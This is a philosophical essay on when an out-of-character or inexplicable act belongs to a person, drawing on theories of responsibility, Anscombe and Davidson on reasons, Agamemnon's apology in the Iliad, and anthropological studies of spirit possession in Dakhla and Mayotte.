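Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an act when it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and moderately responsive to reasons, so the assistants need not settle what the professor cares about. A mechanism here is a way of arriving at an action, such as ordinary deliberation or habit. People using it must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and there must be at least some circumstances in which they would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. If they had to do so every time, nobody would be to blame for ignoring a good reason.

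The emphasis on what actually produced the act comes partly from another of Frankfurt's examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral responsibility. Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to interfere with his thinking if he hesitates. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Critics reply that he may have had some alternative, such as hesitating and forcing Black to act. If the example works, the professor's responsibility depends on how the rebuke came about, not on whether he could have kept quiet.

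Ordinary wrongs committed out of character best support the control view. Suppose an honest bookkeeper steals from her employer once, after planning it for a month and checking when the auditors are due. Her colleagues can blame her without first looking for greed in her character. The professor can be judged in much the same way. If he would have kept quiet had the head of department walked in, he was probably responding to reasons when he spoke.

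The professor may have had control over the rebuke even if he spoke without deliberating. In an example from Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randy promises to buy bourbon on his way to work but gets absorbed in thinking about a paper and drives past the shop. Murray and Vargas hold that he can be responsible for forgetting. On one model of attention, the mind keeps estimating how valuable it would be to attend to different things, and what a person has learned helps keep those estimates in line with their aims. If that is enough for control, a person can also have control over a remark blurted out in anger. But this is a thin sense of "control", since Randy neither chose to forget nor knew that he was forgetting.

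A more basic objection is that control views ignore what an act shows about the person. Imagine two professors with equal self-control who give their assistants the same rebuke. One has despised his assistant for years, and the other is having a bad moment. Most people would blame the first man more. A supporter of the control view can answer that responsiveness to reasons determines whether someone is open to blame at all, and that the ill will in the act helps determine how much. This is a good answer, but it still relies on motives to explain how angry the assistants should be.

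### "He wasn't himself"

Strawson approached the question from the perspective of the people who blame. He contrasted the objective attitude with the participant attitude of people involved in a relationship, who can resent, thank, forgive and quarrel with each other. The pleas "He wasn't himself", "He has been under very great strain" and "He was acting under post-hypnotic suggestion" all suspend the participant attitude, at least for the time of the act. Strawson observed that people normally deal with one another under normal stresses, so they respond differently to what someone does under abnormal stress.

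His three examples differ more than his brief treatment suggests. Strain usually leaves people able to understand and answer for what they did, so it supports reducing blame. A post-hypnotic suggestion, if it really works as people imagine, bypasses the person's own reasons and supports a much fuller excuse. "He wasn't himself" gives no explanation, so how far it excuses the professor depends on what was wrong with him.

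Strawson also described a person whose behaviour is unintelligible to others, "perhaps even to him", in terms of conscious purposes. Others who see him this way are less inclined to demand ordinary goodwill from him, and so to resent him. He becomes a problem of understanding, treatment and control. The no-reason professor's colleagues might gradually come to regard him like this. But Strawson noticed that people can also take the objective attitude towards someone perfectly normal, as a refuge from the strains of involvement. An assistant who is exhausted by being angry with her supervisor may be tempted to decide that he is unwell, but her relief would not be evidence that he is.

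Whether she could be wrong about this depends on how one reads Strawson. Some interpreters take him to mean that being responsible is simply being someone whom others are prone to resent or thank. Khoury finds this implausible because it would make people's reactions almost infallible. He points out that resentment is about the quality of will a person showed, so it can be mistaken. On this reading, which seems better, changing one's attitude to the professor does not by itself change what he is responsible for.

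If "he wasn't himself" means that a different person delivered the rebuke, it is false in all three versions as ordinary observers would understand them. The man who remembers shouting is the man who shouted, and if someone else had shouted, he would have nothing to apologise for. Scanlon notes that even a thought a scientist produced by stimulating the man's brain would be his in the broad sense that it occurred in his mind. Dissociative identity disorder is a harder case, which belongs with the clinical evidence. The phrase can also mean that he had rejected his motive, did not value it, or did not care about it. That can be true, but whether it excuses him depends on which of these matters.

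### Verdicts on the three professors

None of these philosophers discusses the mild professor, so the entries below apply their accounts to him.

| Account | Rejected-paper version | No-reason version | Something-made-me version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identification** | The rebuke is his own, unless he was struggling against his anger. | It is his own by default, since he agrees that he meant it, unless the impulse was like a twitch. | It is not his own if he had rejected the impulse and struggled against it. Disowning it afterwards is not enough. |
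| **Valuing** | It probably conflicts with his values. He is to blame if he was weak, but not if he was unable to stop. | Nobody can connect it with his values. Blame again depends on whether he was able to stop. | It was an unfree act if his story is true. |
| **Whole self** | He is partly to blame. Hurt pride may be deep in him, but it conflicts with his gentleness. | He deserves little blame if the motive was shallow, but nobody knows what it was. | His disowning the rebuke does not settle anything. Blame depends on how well integrated the motive was. |
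| **Self-expression** | It is his own if it expressed concern for his work or reputation. | It is not his own unless something he cares about moved him unnoticed. | The same test applies, whatever he says about it. |
| **Reasons-responsiveness** | He is responsible if he was responding to reasons in the ordinary way. | He is responsible on the same condition, even if he had no particular reason for the rebuke. | He is responsible on the same condition, but not if something bypassed his capacity to respond to reasons. |
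| **Strawson's pleas** | The assistants should resent him less, because he was under strain. | They should resent him, unless they have good grounds for thinking him disturbed. | They should suspend their resentment for the time being if they have good grounds for believing him. |

The accounts differ most over the no-reason professor. Self-expression is chiefly a view about attributability, and it implies that the rebuke may not be attributable to him. Reasons-responsiveness fits accountability better, and by that standard he has no excuse. Reasons-responsiveness gives the more believable answer, because he knowingly insulted someone and was able to respond to her objections. A defender of self-expression can say that he should still apologise, as people do after accidentally breaking a cup. But he did not insult her by accident, and that kind of apology would probably not satisfy her.

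In the case of the professor whose paper was rejected, the main question is whether the professor is fully or only partly to blame. Partial blame is hard to explain with Frankfurt's distinction between what is internal and external to a person, and a test of control can explain it only if control comes in degrees. The whole-self view and Strawson's remarks about strain both allow for partial blame, which is roughly what most assistants would feel.

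The professor who says something made him rebuke his assistant has difficulty apologising. On Strawson's account, asking for forgiveness is partly acknowledging that one's attitude was open to resentment and partly repudiating that attitude for the future. The professor readily repudiates the rebuke, but he can't acknowledge it as his own without giving up his story. He can still say he is sorry it happened if the story is true, but if it is false, he has denied the assistant an acknowledgement he owes her.

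## When an act makes no sense to observers

Most theories of what makes an act a person's own assume that somebody can say why the person did it, but the no-reason professor's colleagues cannot say why he acted as he did. They may conclude that he must have been ill and that they therefore should not blame him. Whether this conclusion is justified depends on what it takes for an act to make sense, and on what they learn about someone from an act that makes no sense to them.

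### The question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957) proposed in *Intention* that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. The question does not apply if people did not know what they were doing. In *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Singh imagines someone spraying grass killer on a lawn, believing it is weed killer. He is intentionally spraying the lawn but not intentionally spraying grass killer, so the same behaviour can be intentional under one description and not under another. The question also does not apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk the body sometimes gives on the edge of sleep. Nor does it apply when the answer mentions only a cause, as when someone knocks a cup off the table because a noise startled her.

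The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* sets out several forms that reason-giving answers can take. They may mention a further aim ("To end the war"), put the act in a certain light ("Out of curiosity"), or mention something past as grounds for doing good or harm to someone ("They attacked us first"). The professor might have rebuked the assistant to frighten her into working harder, out of envy, or to pay her back for a slight. Any of these would let his colleagues see what he saw in rebuking her, even if they thought worse of him for it. But Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. His colleagues could therefore think of a motive that would explain the rebuke and still be wrong about why he gave it.

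"For no particular reason" is also a possible answer. Singh reads Anscombe as allowing that people can act intentionally for no reason, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency credits her with the view that acting intentionally just is acting for a reason. Anscombe's text supports Singh's reading. She compared the question "Why?" with the question of how much money someone has in his pocket, which still applies if the answer is "None". So on her view the professor may have rebuked his assistant intentionally and for no reason.

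Anscombe added that the answer "for no particular reason" does not always make sense. When it doesn't, this is because we cannot understand the person who gives it, not because the words break a rule of language. She also argued that if nobody ever gave any other answer, there would be no such thing as intentional action. So people can act for no reason only because reasons are a normal part of how people act.

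O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, thinks the comparison with the pocket fails. "None" states an amount of money, as the question asked, whereas "No reason" rejects an assumption behind the question, much as "I didn't steal them" does when someone asks "Why did you steal the tarts?" But O'Brien agrees that an act done for no reason can be intentional. A woman idly drumming her fingers on a table knows what she is doing, knows how to do it and controls the movement. Such acts are unusual only because adults are sensitive to their own plans and to moral and social considerations, and so typically act only when they see something in favor of the act.

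This helps to explain why people readily accept "no reason" as an explanation for drumming one's fingers but not for a rebuke. There is hardly any reason not to drum one's fingers. The rebuke upset someone and could have damaged the professor's reputation, so he had several reasons to keep quiet and apparently none to speak. His colleagues naturally suspect that he is hiding his reason or hasn't noticed it, or that something was wrong with him.

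### Wanting a saucer of mud

Anscombe also held that when people want something, others can keep asking what they want it for until they mention some respect in which it is desirable. She thought that if a man says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose and not because there is anything good about having one, the word "want" loses its sense. The desirable feature need not be admirable, though. One of her examples is the thought that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. The thought is monstrous, but someone who gives it as his reason has told us what he sees in the act, and there is no point in asking again what it is for.

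Warren Quinn (1993) described a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. He does not want to hear music or the news. Anyone who knows about this habit can predict what he will do, but the urge does not seem to give him a reason to do it. Quinn concluded that a bare urge cannot make a choice reasonable, because it involves no thought that the act is worth doing.

Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, thinks that Anscombe conflated two ways of failing to understand a desire. In the first, hearers cannot tell what the person wants. "I want a fish" means one thing in a restaurant and another on a riverbank, but "I want a saucer of mud" suggests no familiar setting to settle its meaning. In the second, hearers know what the person wants but are baffled that anyone would want it. If a man wants somebody to bring him a saucer of mud and place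 it in his hands, people find him strange because they understand what he wants.

Lenman also disputes the lesson Quinn drew from the radios. He thinks reasons arise from large, stable patterns of desire, which is why one desire on its own looks senseless. It is easy to understand a man who turns on a radio because he enjoys music, wants pleasure in his life and would regret a joyless one, although this explanation mentions little besides what he wants and believes. Quinn and Lenman disagree about whether values or desires come first, but either account describes what the professor's colleagues are missing. They know what he did and that he meant to do it, but they cannot connect it with anything he thinks worthwhile or with the other things he wants.

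### Acts done out of emotion

Observers can sometimes understand an act without finding any purpose in it. Rosalind Hursthouse (1991) called such acts arational. Her examples include ruffling someone's hair out of affection, jumping for joy, and covering one's face in the dark out of shame. Scarantino and Nielsen repeat the example of gouging out the eyes in a photograph of someone out of hatred. A woman who does this acts intentionally, and she wouldn't do it if she weren't in the grip of hatred, but she doesn't think anything counts in favour of doing it. She does not believe, for instance, that she is injuring the man in the picture.

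Some philosophers reply that she does have a reason, since she wants to scratch out the eyes and believes that moving the scissors in a certain way will do it. Bennett (2016), in *Expressive Actions*, objects that this only makes us ask why she wanted to. He also doubts that people do such things mainly to vent their feelings or tell others about them. He suggests that people do them for their own sake, and that this can be a reason. For example, when he and his brothers carried their grandfather's coffin, one good reason was that it was a fitting way to honour him and do justice to their loss.

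Bennett's suggestion is persuasive about funerals but less so about the photograph, because an attack on a picture may be out of all proportion to anything the man in it did. Bennett does not claim to explain everything people do out of emotion. But if Hursthouse is right about even some of her cases, observers need to look for an emotion as well as an aim before they say that an act makes no sense. Most people would want no explanation of the attack on the photograph beyond "She hates him." The professor who shouted at an assistant after his paper was rejected may also have acted arationally, since shouting could not help the paper, yet nobody finds him hard to understand. In the no-reason version, his colleagues have looked for an emotion and found none.

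### Irrational acts usually make sense

Irrationality is a conflict within a person, and observers can often see both sides of it. Fischer and Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), describe Jennifer, who goes to a basketball game although she judges it best to stay at home and work on a paper with a deadline. She shows weakness of will, but her friends can easily understand her because they know that she enjoys basketball and so has a reason to go.

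An act can also make no sense to observers without being irrational. Suppose a man walks past his own front door three times before going in, because he can see through the window that his daughter is still wrapping his birthday present. He is acting sensibly, but his neighbours are puzzled because they don't know his reason.

Part of a weak-willed act makes no sense to anyone, including the person who does it. In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), Davidson argued that weak-willed people have a reason for what they do, but no reason for doing it rather than what they judge better. Jennifer can give a reason for going to the game, but not for going when she believed that, all things considered, she should stay at home.

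Davidson tried to explain how this is possible in *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982). A man in a park trips over a branch and throws it into a hedge so that it won't hurt anyone. On the tram home, he realises that it may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and returns the branch to the path. Suppose he had already decided that going back was not worth the trouble. His wish to move the branch is a reason to go back, but one he has weighed and found too weak. The wish also causes him to ignore his principle of doing what he thinks best overall, though it is not a reason to ignore that principle.

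One person's desire often causes another person's desire without being a reason for it. In Davidson's example, someone who wants a neighbour to come into the garden grows a beautiful flower there, and the neighbour comes in to look at it. The gardener's wish for a visitor led the neighbour to want to come in, but the neighbour's reason was to see the flower. Davidson proposed that something similar can happen within a single mind if its beliefs and desires fall into groups that can affect one another without supplying reasons. The groups may overlap a great deal, and they need not be agents with plans of their own.

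Davidson's division of the mind may only redescribe the problem, since he drew the boundaries wherever reasoning breaks down. It also doesn't excuse anyone, since the mental states on both sides of a boundary belong to the same person.

### When little of what a person does makes sense

Davidson also argued that people can ascribe irrationality only to someone who is mostly rational. He held that a person can have a particular belief or desire only alongside others that fit with it. Suppose the professor believes that his assistant marked an essay too low. He must then also believe, roughly, that some essays are better than others, that marks are supposed to reflect this, and that she marked this one. If he believed none of these things, nobody would have grounds for ascribing that belief to him rather than some other. The same holds for what he wants and intends. Observers who say that two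 of his attitudes conflict have to know what those attitudes are, which they can know only if most of his other attitudes fit together.

There is a limit to how irrational anyone can be, because as less of what a person says and does makes sense, observers lose their grounds for saying what the person believes, and therefore for saying that the person's beliefs, desires and actions conflict. Davidson also warned that explaining an irrational act too well makes it look rational.

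The no-reason professor is far from this limit. His colleagues know a lot about what he thinks and wants, which is why the rebuke surprised them, and with that knowledge they can reasonably look for a lapse or a hidden motive. Another man might spend several weeks putting books in the oven, answering questions with unrelated words and reacting to nothing anyone tells him. Nobody could call him weak-willed, because nobody could say what he judged best. Demanding an explanation from him would also be pointless.

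Such a man may still make more sense than his neighbours realise. Davidson was writing about what an interpreter with all the relevant evidence could work out, and neighbours have much less evidence. A traveller whose language nobody nearby speaks might also seem to make little sense until a translator arrived.

### Looking for a fault instead of a reason

Daniel Dennett described what people do when they stop looking for reasons. He distinguished three stances for predicting what a person, animal or machine will do. Someone playing a chess computer could take the physical stance and use the laws of physics to work out what its circuits will do. From the design stance, the player would ignore the circuits and expect the program to work as designed. From the intentional stance, the player would treat the computer as a rational opponent that wants to win, and ask what its best move is. The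 intentional stance is by far the easiest to use, and it is the one people normally take with each other.

The intentional stance assumes rationality, so it works badly when behaviour breaks down. According to Rashed, Dennett compared such cases to a damaged device whose behaviour nobody can predict from its design, and implied that fatigue and malfunction can make people similarly unpredictable. Dennett suggested that we then drop to the physical stance. The professor's colleagues would be doing this if they stopped asking what he had against the assistant and began to wonder whether he had a brain tumour.

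Derek Bolton, whose reply Rashed also reports, thinks that people often switch to the physical stance too quickly. Whether someone sees intention in behaviour depends partly on the observer. One may see a child's tantrum as an attempt to get another toy, while a second sees only a tired child. An observer who finds no purpose in an act may therefore have missed one. Bolton argued that the design and intentional stances offer several explanations of a breakdown worth trying before assuming a physical fault.

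Someone taking the design stance might suggest that the professor had hardly slept and that his self-restraint was working as it usually does in very tired people. Someone taking the intentional stance might suggest that he mistook an innocent question for mockery. Observers may also have motives for not looking for an intention. Rashed remarks that there is only a thin line between being unable and being unwilling to see intention in what others do, and gives the example of people who mention "hormones" to cast doubt on someone's rationality. In Dakhla, an observer may instead take the spirit stance, which still explains the act by a purpose but attributes that purpose to a spirit.

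Under Bolton's argument, some interpretations are still better than others, because observers can test some of them. If the professor took the question for mockery, he may well admit it when a friend asks, or react badly to similar questions. If an honest search turns up nothing, a physical fault becomes more likely, and more likely still if his behaviour has also changed in other ways.

The psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers set a firmer limit in *General Psychopathology* (1913). He thought we can often understand how one state of mind arises from another, as when an attack makes someone angry. But he held that some symptoms, above all certain delusions in schizophrenia, are un-understandable in this sense however much a psychiatrist knows about the patient, and that we can only look for their causes. Bolton's warning applies here too, since a psychiatrist who fails to understand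 a patient may not have imagined enough. Jaspers was also classifying symptoms, not deciding whom to blame. And a sudden burst of anger is far more familiar to most people than a delusion.

### From "I cannot understand it" to "he is not responsible"

Observers may not understand an act because they do not know the person's reason, because the person had none, or because the person could not respond to reasons. The professor's colleagues might be equally puzzled in all three cases, but only an inability to respond to reasons clearly excuses him.

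Suppose first that he had a reason. Perhaps he had just discovered that the assistant was selling marks, and he could not tell anyone because the university was investigating her. His colleagues would find the rebuke senseless, although he had good reason to be angry. Or suppose that he wanted to drive her out so that a friend could have her job. They would be just as puzzled, and he would be more to blame than any of them suspected. So their puzzlement cannot show how far he is to blame. If it excused him, people could escape blame by keeping their motives secret, and those with the worst motives would gain the most.

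Having no reason is not much of an excuse either. Suppose the photograph that the woman attacked belonged to her flatmate and was the only copy. Even if Hursthouse is right that the woman saw nothing in favour of the act, she knew what she was destroying, and her flatmate is entitled to be angry. People often blame someone more for causing harm without a reason, because a reason such as provocation might have justified the act or made it less bad.

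A man who knowingly humiliates his assistant for no reason has given her feelings very little weight, and she can resent that even if he bears her no ill will. This is a reply to the objection that resentment is a response to ill will, as Strawson thought, and that someone who acts for no reason may bear none. Those who accept the character condition might still excuse the man if they thought that none of his traits had moved him. But they would be excusing him because no trait moved him, not because he lacked a reason, since a trait such as callousness could move him even if he had no reason.

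This reply assumes that he could have given her feelings more weight. If he could not recognise any reason to keep quiet, or could not have acted on one, he has an excuse, or an exemption if the incapacity affects more than this act. Unintelligibility can be evidence of such an incapacity, since Fischer and Ravizza's test requires an understandable pattern of reasons. For example, a man might stop shouting if somebody in the room wore yellow, but not if a colleague wept, a fire alarm rang or his employer threatened to dismiss him. He responds to something, but nobody could understand what he treats as a reason.

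The capacity to respond to reasons shows in a person's behaviour across many situations, real and imagined, so one senseless act is weak evidence that the person lacks it. Several weeks of senseless behaviour is much stronger evidence. Philosophers disagree about how much of this capacity responsibility requires. Fischer and Ravizza note that Jennifer would presumably have stayed at home if the ticket had cost a thousand dollars. They conclude that the mechanism behind her decision has a general capacity to react to the actual reason she had for staying at home. The mechanism can have this capacity even if Jennifer herself could not have done otherwise that evening. Critics may doubt the conclusion, since a mechanism that reacts to an enormous incentive might still be unable to react to an ordinary one.

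Even when an act makes sense to observers, the person may not be responsible for it. A man whose illness has destroyed his self-restraint may take food from a stranger's plate because he is hungry. Observers can see why he did it, but he may have been unable to stop himself.

The professor's colleagues should therefore ask him more than why he did it. They could ask whether he would have stopped if the assistant had begun to cry, and whether he noticed at the time that she was upset. If he takes the questions seriously and agrees that she deserved better, he can respond to reasons now. That is some evidence that he could do so then, although a brief seizure or a drug might have impaired him temporarily. If he says that something made him do it, he needs to explain what he means. He may mean only that he does not know where the urge came from, which is not an excuse. Being unable to stop would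 be an excuse, but his colleagues would need more evidence than his word.

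## Blaming a god or a spirit in Homer and in fieldwork

The professor who says that something made him rebuke his assistant cannot say what it was. In some societies he could name a god or a spirit, and his colleagues might well believe him. They might still hold him responsible, however. In the Iliad, Agamemnon blamed the gods for his taking Achilles' prize, but he also compensated Achilles for it.

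### Agamemnon's apology

Homer's *Iliad* (translated by A. S. Kline, 2009) is about a quarrel between two Greek leaders during the siege of Troy. When Agamemnon, the commander, has to give up a captive woman, he takes Briseis in her place, a captive the army had awarded to Achilles, its best warrior. Achilles refuses to fight, and many Greeks die.

In Book 19 of the Iliad, Agamemnon and Achilles make peace in front of the army. Agamemnon says that he was not at fault for taking Briseis from Achilles. Zeus, Fate and a Fury (in Greek, an Erinys) blinded his judgement that day, and he asks what choice he had. He adds that Ate, the daughter of Zeus who clouds people's minds, once fooled even Zeus. Surprisingly, he concludes that since he was blinded and Zeus took away his senses, he will compensate Achilles richly. He hands over tripods, cauldrons, horses, gold and seven enslaved women, returns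 Briseis, and swears that he never slept with her.

Achilles accepts the explanation, saying that Agamemnon could never have taken Briseis against his will if Zeus had not decided that many Greeks should die. Odysseus, who arranges the handover, tells Agamemnon to be more just to others in future, and says there is nothing wrong with a king making amends when he was the first to show anger. Nobody suggests that Agamemnon owes less because a god clouded his mind.

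In the same book, Achilles reproaches his horses for leaving his friend Patroclus dead on the field. A goddess gives one of them speech, and it answers that a god killed Patroclus and that the horses were not careless. The horse offers no amends, and nobody expects any, because it claims the horses did nothing wrong. Agamemnon, by contrast, admits that he did wrong and pleads only that his mind was clouded when he did it.

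### Dodds and Williams on the apology

Modern readers often suspect Agamemnon of making excuses. Washington State University's notes on the poem, for instance, describe the speech as yet another story about the quarrel, with "new dynamics of blame". Dodds (1951), in *The Greeks and the Irrational*, rejected this reading. Agamemnon offers compensation precisely because he was blinded, so he is not dodging the penalty. Achilles gives the same explanation much earlier, to his mother in Book 1 and while angrily refusing Agamemnon's gifts in Book 9, so he is not politely helping the king to save face. Dodds thought Agamemnon would have found it harder to admit he was wrong if he had acted of his own volition.

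The word for what came over him is *ate*. According to Dodds, in the *Iliad* it nearly always means a temporary clouding of the mind, a kind of partial insanity that people attributed to an outside power. It need not involve wickedness. Homer says that Glaucus swapped his gold armour for bronze because Zeus took away his wits. *Dodds and the Irrational* points out that Penelope, in the *Odyssey*, also attributes Helen's elopement to *ate* and a god. Dodds admitted that such phrases may sometimes mean no more than "What the dickens prompted you?", but argued that even a figure of speech must have an origin.

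He looked for this origin in how Homer describes character. Homer often treats character as knowledge, so that a savage man "knows" savage things. Anything a man does not know in this sense is not part of him, and if he acts on it, it must have come from outside him. On this account, when a person's act did not fit his known dispositions, Homer's characters attributed it to a god or some other power. The mild professor would fit this account well, since he "knows" only gentle things.

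Agamemnon fits less well, because he is overbearing from the start of the poem and taking another man's prize seems quite like him. His act needed explaining because it was such a foolish thing for a commander to do in the middle of a war. Glaucus's bargain was also foolish rather than unlike him, as far as anyone can tell. So Homer's characters seem to mention *ate* when they cannot account for an act, whether or not it is out of character.

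Bernard Williams, in *Shame and Necessity* (1993), argued that scholars had made Greek ideas of responsibility look stranger than they were. He thought that any conception of responsibility has to deal with four matters: who brought about the harm, whether they intended it, whether they were in a normal state of mind, and who has to make up for it. Societies combine these differently, and he did not think there was a single correct way to do so. Agamemnon took Briseis intentionally but was not in a normal state of mind, and he has to make up for it. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus accidentally leaves a storeroom door open, which lets his father's enemies arm themselves, and he says that he alone is to blame.

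The Greek word that Telemachus accepts and Agamemnon rejects is *aitios*. In Kline's translation Agamemnon says that "the fault" was not his, in a version published by the University of Victoria he denies being "responsible", and in Dodds's he denies being "the cause". How evasive he seems in English therefore depends on the translation. On Williams's reading, Agamemnon is distancing himself from the state of mind in which he acted. He does not deny that he took Briseis or that he owes Achilles for it.

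So an outside cause need not cancel a person's liability, meaning their duty to make up for a harm. This case is less clear on whether such a cause cancels blame. If Dodds is right that early Greek justice depended only on the act and not on intent, Agamemnon would have owed compensation whatever his state of mind, much as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite. But Odysseus's advice to be more just suggests that Agamemnon owed something more, since the advice would be odd if the injustice had been entirely a god's.

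The professor who says that something made him do it, and so has trouble apologising, could also follow Agamemnon's example. He could keep his story and still tell the assistant that it is up to him to put things right. That would give her more than a denial, though it might not satisfy her.

### Jinn in the Dakhla oasis

People still explain conduct by outside agents in much of the world. In a survey published in 1968, which Rashed cites, the anthropologist Erika Bourguignon found institutionalised spirit possession in 360 of 488 societies, or 74 per cent. The figure was 81 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and 77 per cent around the Mediterranean. Her survey counted societies, so it does not show how often their members blame a spirit for someone's conduct, or whether they then excuse the person.

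Rashed (2015), in *From Powerlessness to Control*, studied Dakhla, an oasis in Egypt's Western Desert, from May 2009 to April 2010. He combined participant observation in daily life and at healing sessions with interviews of eleven healers and fifty-six other residents. The oasis had many healers who treated people by reciting the Qur'an, but no mental health services, and a family who wanted a psychiatrist had to travel 600 kilometres to Asyut or 1,000 to Cairo. Residents also had physical theories of madness. One was that a shock or a blow to the head forms a drop of blood that settles on the nerves.

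In his later paper Rashed listed five situations that lead people in Dakhla to talk of jinn.

| Situation | What people notice | Why they doubt that it comes from the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Marital discord** | A husband and wife quarrel and are miserable. | Nothing in their relationship gives them a reason to. |
| **Unorthodox love** | A man desires and obeys his wife to an extent that other men find excessive. | It is not appropriate to desire a woman, or this particular woman, so much. |
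| **Inability to marry** | A man or woman in their thirties feels low around suitors or keeps rejecting eligible ones. | There is no reason to turn down a suitable spouse. |
| **Unwanted compulsions** | Someone feels desires that the community does not accept, such as homosexual ones. | A person cannot desire someone of the same sex. |
| **Madness** | Someone roams aimlessly, talks to himself, is preoccupied with fire or sleeps outdoors. | No normal person would behave like this. |

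People also want to know why the jinni chose this person. It may have been bad luck, or the jinni may have become infatuated with the victim. Most often they suspect that somebody who wishes the victim harm paid a sorcerer to send the jinni. They also think that people who neglect their prayers are easier targets. So even a victim may be partly to blame, roughly as a driver who skipped his medication may be partly to blame for a seizure at the wheel.

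To find out whether a jinni is involved, the healer puts his right hand on the person's forehead and loudly recites verses from the Qur'an. Sometimes a jinni takes over the body and speaks. The healer asks its name and religion, why it came and whether a sorcerer sent it, and then negotiates its departure. More commonly, the person trembles, gets a headache, screams, cries, tries to leave or smiles oddly, and the healer concludes from any one of these that a jinni is present. The session is a weak test because an anxious person might react in one of these ways to the healer's hand and voice alone.

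Rashed describes one jinni as if he were a neighbour. Girgis is fifty, a Coptic Christian with a wife and two children, and lives at the far end of the oasis. A farmer walked onto his home without knowing it was there and damaged it. Girgis was furious, so he woke the farmer at night, kept him in a bad mood all day and stopped him from praying at the mosque. The farmer went to a healer, who reminded Girgis that Christians and Muslims are both people of the Book and should not harass each other, and assured him that the farmer had not meant to trespass.

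The healer tells the jinni, Girgis, that the man Girgis is tormenting "didn't know", which is one of the pleas that Strawson classed as excuses. Pleading would be pointless if Girgis could not resent an injury and see that this one was innocent. People in Dakhla think of jinn as persons in this full sense. Jinn work, marry and raise families, they can tell right from wrong, and they are liable to trial and punishment. Healers try not to harm them without need, partly because they fear revenge and partly because they think persons deserve respect. A healer has more hope of persuading a Muslim jinni, whom he can remind of his religious duties, than a pagan one, who may have no scruples about hurting people.

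### How the spirit stance works

Suppose a quiet man in Dakhla begins to roam the edge of the desert at night and light fires (the man is invented, but his behaviour is of the kind Rashed lists). His neighbours first try to explain this by what he wants and believes, as they would with anyone. They find nothing that would make it reasonable, so they decide that it does not come from him. Dennett would expect them to drop to the physical stance at this point and suspect a fault in the man's brain, but they suppose that a jinni is involved and ask what it wants. Jinn are restless and like fire and deserted places, so the roaming makes sense again as something a jinni would do.

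The spirit stance takes agency away from the person but still treats the behaviour as intended. Rashed points out that people who believed in possession had been trying to find meaning in madness for centuries before psychoanalysts and others did.

Whose intention lies behind the behaviour depends on whether the possession is executive or pathogenic. Rashed takes this distinction from the anthropologist Emma Cohen. In executive possession, the spirit may replace the person entirely or only for certain acts, and the person is often unaware of this but may remain conscious. In pathogenic possession, the behaviour is not, strictly speaking, the spirit's own, but it can still serve someone's purpose. If sorcery is involved, the jinni is carrying out the plan of a client who wanted the victim to look mad and lose his standing.

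If a jinni spoke through the professor, his assistant's complaint is against the jinni. But if a jealous rival paid a sorcerer to ruin the professor's good name, he is a victim too, and her complaint is mainly against the rival.

One objection is that the spirit stance is only the intentional stance applied to a different agent. Rashed agrees that it is a form of the intentional stance, but thinks it is distinctive because people adopt it only after they give up explaining the behaviour by the person's own mind. That is a difference in how people come to adopt the stance, and they may still explain a jinni's behaviour the same way they explain a neighbour's. However, Rashed claims only that the spirit stance is a variant of the intentional stance.

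Another objection is that it is really a physical stance, because healers sometimes say that jinn act on particular organs, much as a virus might. He replies that people regard jinn, unlike viruses, as persons whose character one can get to know. The reply works well for Girgis, whose grievance explains everything he did to the farmer. It works less well when a healer attributes somebody's headaches to a jinni without learning what it wants, because that explanation gives the patient little more information than blaming a virus would.

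The spirit stance may also help people predict behaviour. If jinn exist, people can predict what a jinni will do from what it wants. Rashed thinks that even if there are no jinn, and the person is the only agent present, knowing that a spirit is vengeful, for example, can help when people take on the traits of the spirit they believe they have. He knew of a Muslim man in Dakhla who, believing that a Christian spirit possessed him, stopped going to the mosque, read the Bible and prayed to Jesus. A woman with a mischievous spirit behaved mischievously, which was out of character. In Brazil, a very impatient woman became calmer after she had learned to act as a medium for the patient spirit of an old slave.

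These people acted out of character, but their families could predict their behaviour because they knew what the spirit was like. The no-reason professor's colleagues have no second character on which to base a prediction. The successful predictions are not evidence that spirits exist, because anyone who believes that a mischievous spirit has taken hold of her, and whose neighbours believe it too, knows how she is expected to behave.

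### Holding a spirit to its word

On the island of Mayotte in the western Indian Ocean, people expect spirits to keep promises. In *How to Make Up One's Mind*, Lambek describes his friend Mohedja, who acted as a medium for several spirits. In 1980 he learned that she had a new female spirit, Maimouna, who asked him to pay for her initiation ceremony. He agreed, on condition that she would not grow impatient or make Mohedja ill before his next visit, for which he set no date. He came back five years later. Maimouna had not appeared in the meantime, but she remembered the arrangement. The ceremony went ahead, although Mohedja's grown-up daughters said they had forgotten that Maimouna existed, and they did not want to see their middle-aged mother go through another undignified public ceremony.

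Lambek explains that people in Mayotte regard each spirit as one continuous person and can hold it to what it said earlier. A good medium must therefore keep track of what each of her spirits has promised, and to whom. If she falls ill in connection with possession, people usually take it as a sign that she or the spirit has wronged the other. Possession added to Mohedja's commitments rather than helping her avoid them.

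A spirit can also disagree with its medium. In 1985 an Air India flight out of Toronto exploded over the Atlantic at about the time Lambek and his family were due to leave Canada for Mayotte. Mohedja's household was frightened for them and consulted a trusted diviner, a spirit called Mze Bunu, who spoke through Mohedja. He assured the household the family was safe. When Mohedja came out of her trance and her husband told her this, she did not believe it, and she went to the airport unsure whether anyone would arrive. Lambek argues that people are wrong to assume either that one of these views must have been her real one or that only someone with a single, settled mind can be answerable for what they say.

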